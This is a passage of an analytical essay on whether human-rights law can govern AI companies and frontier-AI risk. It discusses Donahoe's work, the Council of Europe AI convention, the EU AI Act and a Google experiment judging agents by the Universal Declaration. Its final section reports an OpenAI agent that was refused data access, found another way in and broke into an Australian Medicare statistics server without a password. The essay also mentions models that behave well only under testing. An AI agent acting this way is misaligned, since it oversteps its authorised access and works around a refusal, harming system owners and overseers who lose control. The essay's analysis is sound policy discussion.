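Enforcement also faces the two obstacles that Donahoe conceded in her essay on internet governance. The essay is undated, but she almost certainly wrote it in the second half of 2019, a few months after her article with Metzger. It sets priorities for "the next decade" and appeared in a collection whose contributors discussed a UN panel's report from June 2019.

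In *Governance Challenges in the Global Digital Ecosystem*, Donahoe lists cross-border operation among the features of digital society that make it hard to govern. If a California company sells facial recognition to a repressive government abroad, that government's courts are unlikely to help anyone harmed by it. The UNGPs encourage the seller's government to set expectations for the company's conduct overseas, but their commentary says that human-rights law does not generally require that government to regulate such conduct.

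Even a regulator willing to enforce the law can struggle to do so. In 2024 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Clearview AI €30.5 million. Clearview replied that it had no office or customers in the European Union and called the decision unenforceable.

The other obstacle is that large platforms act like governments. When a platform uses AI to remove posts, it limits the speech of hundreds of millions of people, who cannot vote it out or take it to a constitutional court. Donahoe called the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights "a significant normative development" because they at least give companies a responsibility of their own. But that responsibility depends heavily on companies assessing themselves honestly.

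### Impact assessments and unused ethics tools

The April 2019 conference included a session on how companies do this work. According to the Global Digital Policy Incubator's programme, Donahoe gave the opening welcome, but someone else moderated that session.

Steve Crown, Microsoft's deputy general counsel for human rights, and Chloe Poynton of Article One, a consultancy that advises companies on human rights, presented an impact assessment their organisations had worked on together. Crown said a company should keep revising its assessment as a "living document". One of their methods was saliency mapping, which The Stanford Daily described as a way of finding which inputs most influence an AI system's output. But in human-rights work the term usually means identifying the rights at risk of the most severe harm, and the speakers may well have meant that.

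Crown and Poynton acknowledged problems. It was hard to tell whether a company had caused, contributed to or was only linked to a harm, and Crown stressed that each calls for a different response. Poynton pointed out that people may not know that an AI system has harmed them, as when it never shows them a job advertisement. They then cannot ask for a remedy. She also accepted that assessments would not protect society from cumulative effects such as mass job losses. These admissions carry some weight because both speakers did such assessments for a living.

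Kathy Baxter of Salesforce reported a gap between creating ethical tools and using them, which fits Donahoe's complaint about voluntary ethics. Her report comes from a conference talk, so it is only a rough indication. A company can also leave an impact assessment unused just as easily as an ethical tool. Baxter recommended measures of success and support from senior executives, which might help, although Su's worry about companies working to their own indicators applies to both the tools and the assessments.

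Legislators can make due diligence compulsory. France did so for its largest companies in 2017, and the EU adopted a directive in 2024 that it has since narrowed and delayed. These laws are some of the best evidence for Donahoe's side because they show how soft law can become binding. But the EU directive mainly concerns supply chains and doesn't cover what customers do with a product, so it would not apply to a police force's use of facial recognition.

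### What governments put in their AI strategies

If human-rights law is to bind companies through states, governments' AI plans should show some sign of it. Bradley and colleagues set out to analyse every national AI strategy that a state had formally adopted before 1 January 2020. More than 25 states and regional organisations, most of them rich and none in Africa, had published a strategy since Canada released the first in 2017. The researchers worked from English texts and translations, and could not obtain an English version of Poland's strategy. They also reviewed the literature and interviewed seven human-rights defenders and experts on AI governance. Canada's foreign ministry commissioned the study.

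A majority of the strategies mentioned human rights, but most did so only in passing. Privacy came up most often, followed by equality. Several governments wrote at length about AI's effect on jobs without treating work as a right. Almost all the governments wanted to prevent harm, but very few explained how, even though their strategies were often detailed on other subjects. Stanford HAI picked out Norway, Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands as countries that emphasised human rights, though none had a concrete and systematic plan.

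A government may protect people through privacy or equality laws that its AI strategy does not mention, so the review is weak evidence about how well people were protected. It is better evidence that governments' existing duties had little influence on how they planned for AI. Bradley and colleagues suggested that some governments cared little about rights, some put economic or geopolitical competition first, and others did not know what a strategy that respected rights would look like. They recommended specific commitments, incentives or requirements for companies, and complaint procedures.

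The second edition, published in April 2021, extended the analysis to 1 March, when more than 40 states and regional organisations had AI strategies. Bradley and colleagues could not review those of Poland, Cyprus, Latvia and Indonesia. Their main findings hardly changed. A new chapter compared regions and found that Argentina, Colombia and Uruguay all stressed human rights throughout their strategies, while the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar concentrated on data and on attracting business. European governments paid less attention to rights than to economic benchmarks, perhaps because they assumed their commitment to EU documents was enough.

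Donahoe, whom the authors thank in both editions, discussed the first with Stanford HAI. She said that governments now had to make sure that impact assessments happened, and to set up institutions that could reduce risks and remedy violations. She also said, "We are in the early days when it comes to public understanding" of what such assessments are worth. The aim was "to remind governments" of their existing commitments. If governments need reminding of their legal duties, they are probably under little pressure to fulfil them.

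### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. It is the first international treaty meant to bind states on AI and human rights.

The Council of Europe's AI convention (2024) requires each party to apply it to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a party must "address risks and impacts", but may either apply the convention's obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures". The first, stricter rule would cover a firm that ran face scans for the police, but probably not one that only sold them the software.

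The parties to the convention must provide remedies for violations of human rights, to the extent that their international obligations already require it. They must also give affected people enough information to contest a decision, and consider whether to ban certain uses. But they need not apply any of this to activities that protect national security. The convention does not cover defence or most research on systems that are not yet available for use. Each party must report on its progress to a conference of the parties, and the convention sets up no court.

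Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, compared the published drafts and found that negotiators had reduced protection, partly by choosing to regulate private actors "only indirectly". She thinks the convention's general wording does not necessarily make its obligations weak, since states must read them together with human-rights law.

The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) reported that one of its committees regretted that the draft AI treaty did not cover public and private actors equally, and wanted member states to apply it fully to companies when they ratified it. The Assembly considered voluntary ethical principles "not adequate and sufficient tools to regulate AI", as quoted in the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). That is very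 close to Donahoe and Metzger's position, but the negotiators still left the treatment of companies largely to each government.

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists three parties or signatories that have recorded how they will address companies. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies. Ukraine will take other measures, which it does not specify. The EU will apply the obligations through its AI Act.

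As of late October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, and only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. It will not enter into force, or bind any government to regulate AI companies, until it has five ratifications, at least three of them from the Council's member states. The EU is not a member state, and none of its 27 countries has signed separately, so those three must come from countries such as Norway, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

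The United States signed the convention on the first day, while Donahoe was Special Envoy, but has not ratified it. The US State Department (2024) announced that Richard Verma, a deputy secretary of state, had travelled to Vilnius to sign, and described the convention as a baseline for AI activities "by governments". Donahoe's post does not show that she negotiated the text or arranged the signature.

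For now, companies that sell AI in Europe have more reason to worry about the AI Act. Its rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026), and the European Commission can fine a model developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also bans most police use of live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for serious crimes and threats.

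The EU's AI Act is the clearest case of a public authority imposing enforceable duties on AI companies partly to protect fundamental rights. An ethics code cannot impose such duties by itself. But human-rights law was not the only influence on the Act, which borrows much of its design from product-safety law. The EU's preparations for it also included ethics guidelines, which an expert group published in 2019.

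### The State Department's guidance

Castro's *State Department Risks Overlooking Potential of AI For Human Rights* recounts that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required the State Department to produce guidance on managing risks to human rights. Castro wanted the department to consider what would be lost by not using AI as well, which is reasonable, since a useful medical system can serve the right to health.

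The US State Department published its *Risk Management Profile for Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* on 25 July 2024 to make human-rights concepts usable by technologists, who often do not know them. The profile followed the four steps of an existing American framework for AI risk: govern, map, measure and manage. In the *Letter from Senators Welch and Durbin on the Use of AI* (2024), the two US senators welcomed it as a practical guide and "a critical first step". The profile was only advice, so companies were free to ignore it.

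The profile came from the Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy, where Donahoe served as envoy. The State Department calls human rights an "internationally recognized, universally applicable normative basis" for assessing technology in the profile. Donahoe had told Stanford HAI in 2020 that they were "a globally recognized, universally applicable set of norms". The similar wording may reflect her influence or just how people in this field write. The profile is a government document, and neither its wording nor her post establishes that she wrote it.

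President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The profile was still on the US State Department's main website that month, but by September it was on an archive site for the 2021–2025 administration. Companies can still read it there and follow it voluntarily.

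## Whether human-rights law reaches frontier-AI risks

Most human-rights complaints about AI concern particular people, such as a driver whom police detain after a false match. People who work on the safety of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) often worry instead that somebody will use such a model to cause a disaster or that its developers will lose control of it, with damage that in the worst case nobody could repair.

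Donahoe and Metzger thought a human-rights approach was the most likely to deal with "the full range of societal concerns that AI raises". If they were right, it should also be of some use for frontier-AI risks.

### Zeid and Altman in June 2018

Donahoe was bringing human-rights and AI leaders together as early as 11 June 2018, when she moderated an hour-long conversation at Stanford between Zeid Ra'ad Al Hussein, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, and Sam Altman, then co-chairman of OpenAI. Two months earlier, OpenAI had published a charter committing it to make artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefit all of humanity.

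The Global Digital Policy Incubator's programme lists the speakers but not what they said, so the meeting is evidence only of contact between the two fields. The other sessions dealt with the future of work, the design of AI products and trust in online information, and one workshop covered discrimination in machine learning. No session title mentioned AGI or loss of control.

The organisers' theme was "human rights by design", which means considering a technology's effects on rights while engineers are still building it. Safety researchers also want to fix a system before its release.

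### AGI in the 2019 article

In a 2019 article, Donahoe and Metzger devoted one paragraph to AGI, which they defined as AI that matches or exceeds human reasoning. They wrote that the "grimmest worries" were of machines taking control of society, or of autonomous weapons turning on their creators. They attributed both worries to AGI, and said that it "does not yet exist and may never exist". They then discussed facial recognition, bias and lost jobs.

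When Donahoe and Metzger matched rights to harms, they offered the right to life as a foundation for dealing with autonomous weapons "that move beyond human control". A few pages earlier in the article, they had treated much the same danger as speculation. The later passage is better, because a drone with bad targeting software can kill the wrong people without anything like human intelligence.

Their claim that AGI "may never exist" was reasonable in 2019, when experts disagreed about whether anyone could build it, but it is no longer a good reason to leave AGI out of a plan for governing AI. By late 2026 the strongest models can match specialists at much of mathematics and programming, and companies run them as agents, which plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Google DeepMind has an AGI Safety and Alignment Team, which Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent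 Work (July 2026)*, call the company's main group working on technical approaches to existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparable. People still argue about what would count as AGI and when it will arrive.

### The Stanford panel of February 2024

On 14 February 2024 Donahoe moderated another Stanford event, this time about generative AI and as a US official.

Stanford HAI's *Where Generative AI Meets Human Rights* (2024) reports that High Commissioner Volker Türk, in the main speech, called the human-rights framework "the one cross-cutting set of laws we have in place" for AI's challenges. The Stanford Daily reported that he also said companies and countries had "largely failed" to uphold human rights as they developed AI. His examples were election propaganda, deepfakes, discrimination and threats to privacy and work. He described human rights as a "long-term"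 and "intergenerational" model of governance. That model could cover frontier risk, but neither account reports that he applied it to a loss of control over AI.

Nate Persily, a Stanford law professor, said that AI's uses were hard to foresee. He said the team behind ChatGPT had not imagined that people would write code with it, and that coding now made up more than half of its use. Unforeseen uses make human-rights due diligence harder, because it depends on a company foreseeing how its product might hurt people.

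Peggy Hicks of the UN Human Rights Office said that the UN had called for a pause in the use of AI where violations were most likely, but that AI seemed to be advancing fastest in those areas. Governments were also writing exemptions for the police and national security. She thought the debate was too polarised between visions of AI destroying the world and AI saving it, and wanted people "to engage in both conversations at the same time".

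Only Stanford HAI reports what Donahoe said, and it paraphrases her. She and Raffi Krikorian, a technology executive, said AI was developing too fast for the public and policymakers to keep up. She also agreed with Hicks that the problems cross borders and that solutions need wide participation. She then asked the panellists whether they were optimistic. Her job was to draw out other people, and these remarks show very little of her own opinion of frontier risk.

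### Donahoe's interest in alignment

Donahoe's current interest in alignment research and AI assurance, listed in the World Economic Forum's biography, sounds like a move towards the safety researchers.

The Freeman Spogli Institute's biography of Donahoe mentions "technical methods for aligning AI with democratic norms and standards" as a research priority, but doesn't make clear whether the priority is hers or the Incubator's. This may be less of a move toward frontier-AI risks than it sounds, because "alignment" covers several kinds of work. Aligning a chatbot with democratic norms might mean getting it to treat political parties fairly, while a researcher worried about catastrophe would want to know whether an AI agent will let people switch it off.

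In February 2026, Donahoe and Komaitis touched on how to control AI agents that use tools, open databases and act autonomously. They said technical standards determine "who can intervene when systems fail", and they wanted governments to set enforceable expectations for logging, evaluation and human oversight, all of which would help people control such agents. But their main worry was that countries would come to depend on foreign suppliers, and they didn't mention catastrophic risk.

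Donahoe has said little about frontier risk in her own name. An investment in alignment does not mean she has changed her mind about human-rights law, since she may see alignment as a way to put that law into practice, or simply as a good business.

### Whether frontier risk is a distraction

In November 2023 Britain hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where governments agreed to cooperate on the risks of frontier AI. A month later David Kaye, the UN's former expert on free expression, warned that the international race to lead on AI could miss "the central dangers AI poses to human rights" (Kaye 2023, *The race to lead on AI risks sidelining human rights*).

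Just Security's *Beyond AI Safety Narratives*, a 2024 essay by human-rights advocates, makes the case more fully. Welfare algorithms have already threatened people's access to public services, and facial recognition has restricted protest. The people who suffer most tend to have little say over AI policy. Many signatories of a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models were building such models themselves, and carried on. The advocates conclude that "AI safety" now distracts from unequal harm. Like Donahoe and Metzger, they see no need to "reinvent the wheel".

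There is some evidence for this in Britain. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the government's promised AI bill was meant for "tomorrow's models, not today's", and that its plan for expanding AI did not mention human rights. But the Bletchley declaration mentioned human rights, bias and privacy, and the EU adopted its AI Act the following year. Attention to frontier risk evidently did not stop governments from legislating on present harms.

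The charge of distraction also depends on how large the future risk is. If there is a serious chance that AI will kill a great many people, governments should spend time on it, even if some of the people warning about it have mixed motives. The Just Security essay does not estimate that chance.

Some human-rights bodies now consider both existential risk and more immediate harms from AI. In *Joint Committee on Human Rights inquiry into artificial intelligence and human rights* (2025), Alton, the committee's chair, describes quoting Stephen Hawking's and Geoffrey Hinton's warnings about existential threats at one of its hearings. The committee later invited Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that people could control a superintelligent AI, and its *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025) lists him as a witness. In February 2026 its members questioned the AI minister and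 executives from Meta and Microsoft about existential risk as well as child safety and misinformation (Computer Weekly, *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*).

The Institute for Human Rights and Business has also addressed human-rights and frontier-AI risks together. Its *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists loss of control, accidents and malicious use as possible causes of large-scale harm. It calls for independent checks and mandatory disclosure of incidents, which would be useful against either kind of risk.

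### What a law of duties and remedies can do

A more basic objection from safety researchers is that human-rights law sets out what governments, and through them companies, owe to people, but not how to make a model follow instructions or detect one that behaves well only during tests. A company could consult everyone affected, publish its impact assessments and still release a system it couldn't stop. The right to a remedy would also be useless after a big enough catastrophe, since it depends on a surviving victim to bring the claim and a court to hear it.

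Human-rights law requires prevention as well as remedies, which weakens the point about remedies. In 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people who lived beside it. An expert report had warned the authorities two years earlier. A man who had lost nine relatives took the case to the European Court of Human Rights, which held in 2004 that Turkey had violated the right to life. The judges said states must regulate how dangerous activities are licensed, run and supervised. If an AI company's own researchers warned that a model could cause mass deaths, a similar argument would apply to a government that ignored the warning.

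The UN Guiding Principles support the same conclusion, because under them companies should judge the severity of a harm partly by whether anyone can put it right. Donahoe and Metzger wrote that remedies matter but that "anticipating damage and heading it off are better still".

The UN General Assembly went further in March 2024 with a non-binding resolution, quoted in Just Security, that called on states not to use AI applications that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law". Taken literally, that would rule out using a model that its operators cannot control well enough to protect life. But the resolution is about using such systems, and a dangerous model could do harm while its developers are still testing it.

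People knew how to vent methane in 1993, so the court could blame Turkey for not doing it. Nobody yet has a dependable method for controlling an AI much more capable than its makers, so a court would have to accept a company's best efforts or order it to stop. The judges could not determine from the right to life alone how much testing is enough. The government might also reply that the danger was too speculative to require action, much as Donahoe and Metzger did in 2019, though that argument gets less plausible as models improve.

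Human-rights law can give a government a reason to license frontier models, send in outside testers or ban a model that fails their tests, but the tests have to come from safety research.

### Google's experiment with the Universal Declaration

Some researchers also want to use human rights in the technical work itself. *Can AI Agents Be Aligned with Human Rights?* (Vazquez Llorente, Javed and Prabhakaran, 2026) describes an experiment in which three Google employees turned the Universal Declaration into a standard for judging AI agents. Donahoe was not an author. Prabhakaran had been working on the idea for some years and co-wrote *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022).

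The team took 100 simulated cases in which an AI agent had failed at a task. They used two small language models, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-5-mini, as judges to flag the error and propose a better response. The judges worked under two sets of rules, one of which came from the Universal Declaration and core human-rights principles. The other was AIR 2024, a catalogue of AI risks compiled from eight government policies and 16 corporate guidelines.

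The human-rights rules also required the judges to weigh two factors that lawyers use to assess how serious a harm is. The first is vulnerability, which means taking extra caution when an action could hurt disadvantaged people. The second is irremediability, or whether anyone could reverse the harm, so a lost life counts for more than lost money.

In the one case that the article describes in detail, a user asks an agent whether a new self-locking surgical suture can be patented. The agent overlooks an earlier description in a Japanese manual and wrongly says yes. The judge caught the mistake under both sets of rules. Under AIR 2024, it treated the answer as risky advice in a regulated industry and recommended disclaimers and a patent attorney. Under the human-rights rules, it identified a risk that a patent would keep an affordable device from patients. It recommended consulting clinical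 and legal experts and considering licences that would protect access in poor countries.

Vazquez Llorente and colleagues think the second answer is better because it considers people who never used the agent, which is a real advantage. But the agent's actual failure was not searching foreign-language sources carefully enough, and neither piece of advice, as they report it, tells it to search them more carefully. A user who wanted to know whether a patent was available might also find a suggestion about humanitarian licensing irrelevant.

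The team calls the work an exploratory proof of concept. The article reports no scores, so it doesn't show how often the human-rights rules caught something that AIR 2024 missed, or how often the two judges agreed. All 100 cases were failures, so the experiment could not show how often the rules would flag harmless behaviour. The team treated the judges' feedback as a stand-in for what training might do but didn't train an agent on it, which leaves open whether such training would change an agent's behaviour.

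Better behaviour towards outsiders also does not ensure that an agent stays under control. An agent that has learned to promote the right to health might treat that right as a reason to ignore limits set by its user. Vazquez Llorente and colleagues recognise part of this problem and want rules that stop agents from settling conflicts between rights on their own. They also accept that no single international document can resolve such conflicts.

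Other researchers have tested what models know and say about rights. *UDHRBench* (2026) put 1,124 questions to four widely used models, and experts checked all 4,496 answers against the Universal Declaration. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues ran 1,152 scenarios in eight languages on eleven models and found systematic biases in which limits on rights the models accepted.

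*Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026) gives the best reason for this work. Developers often train models on the preferences of people who rate their answers, and a majority can prefer something that violates a minority's rights. Human-rights law provides a standard that does not change with the ratings. But all three studies examine models' answers rather than their actions, and a model that explains the right to privacy perfectly could still break into a server when acting as an agent.

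### The Medicare breach

An OpenAI agent broke into a server in June 2026. The case is useful for comparing a human-rights analysis with a safety researcher's, though it has no connection with Donahoe or the Google experiment.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the Australian government released. The agent was an internal one, without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. It first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. Early on 19 June it turned to a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without a password, then read internal files and retrieved both public and non-public data. (Anthony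 Albanese, the prime minister, originally gave the date as 18 July.)

Privacy is the obvious right to consider, because Medicare handles the health claims of nearly everyone in Australia, but the case for a privacy violation is weak. This website held only aggregate figures, and there is no identifiable victim to compensate. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached personal information or patient records, and the government also said that it had not, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). A human-rights impact assessment might well have approved the task beforehand, since research on health spending sounds harmless.

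The incident is much more serious as a failure of control. When the agent was refused access, it looked for another way in, though nobody had asked it to. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of runs, but did not tell Australia until 10 September. It emailed an address meant for public tip-offs, where the message went unread for almost 36 hours. Australia's security agencies had noticed nothing. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, compared the data to something behind a low fence and said "the point is it was unintended". The same conduct could have exposed patient records if the agent had found a weakness in a different server.

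Human-rights law has more to offer on what should happen after such an incident. A government cannot protect people from an agent it doesn't know about, so its duty to protect them is a good argument for making companies report incidents quickly, whether or not personal data leaked. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that Albanese described the breach in a speech to the UN and complained to Altman about the delay. Altman was also in New York, where he and other heads of AI companies had just urged the UN to regulate their technology.

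But the Australian government was able to respond without human-rights law. It set up an inquiry that would consider criminal charges against OpenAI, and it now plans an AI safety law for 2027. To prevent a repeat, that law would have to require technical measures, such as monitoring that stops an agent when it starts attacking a server and immediately alerts a person.
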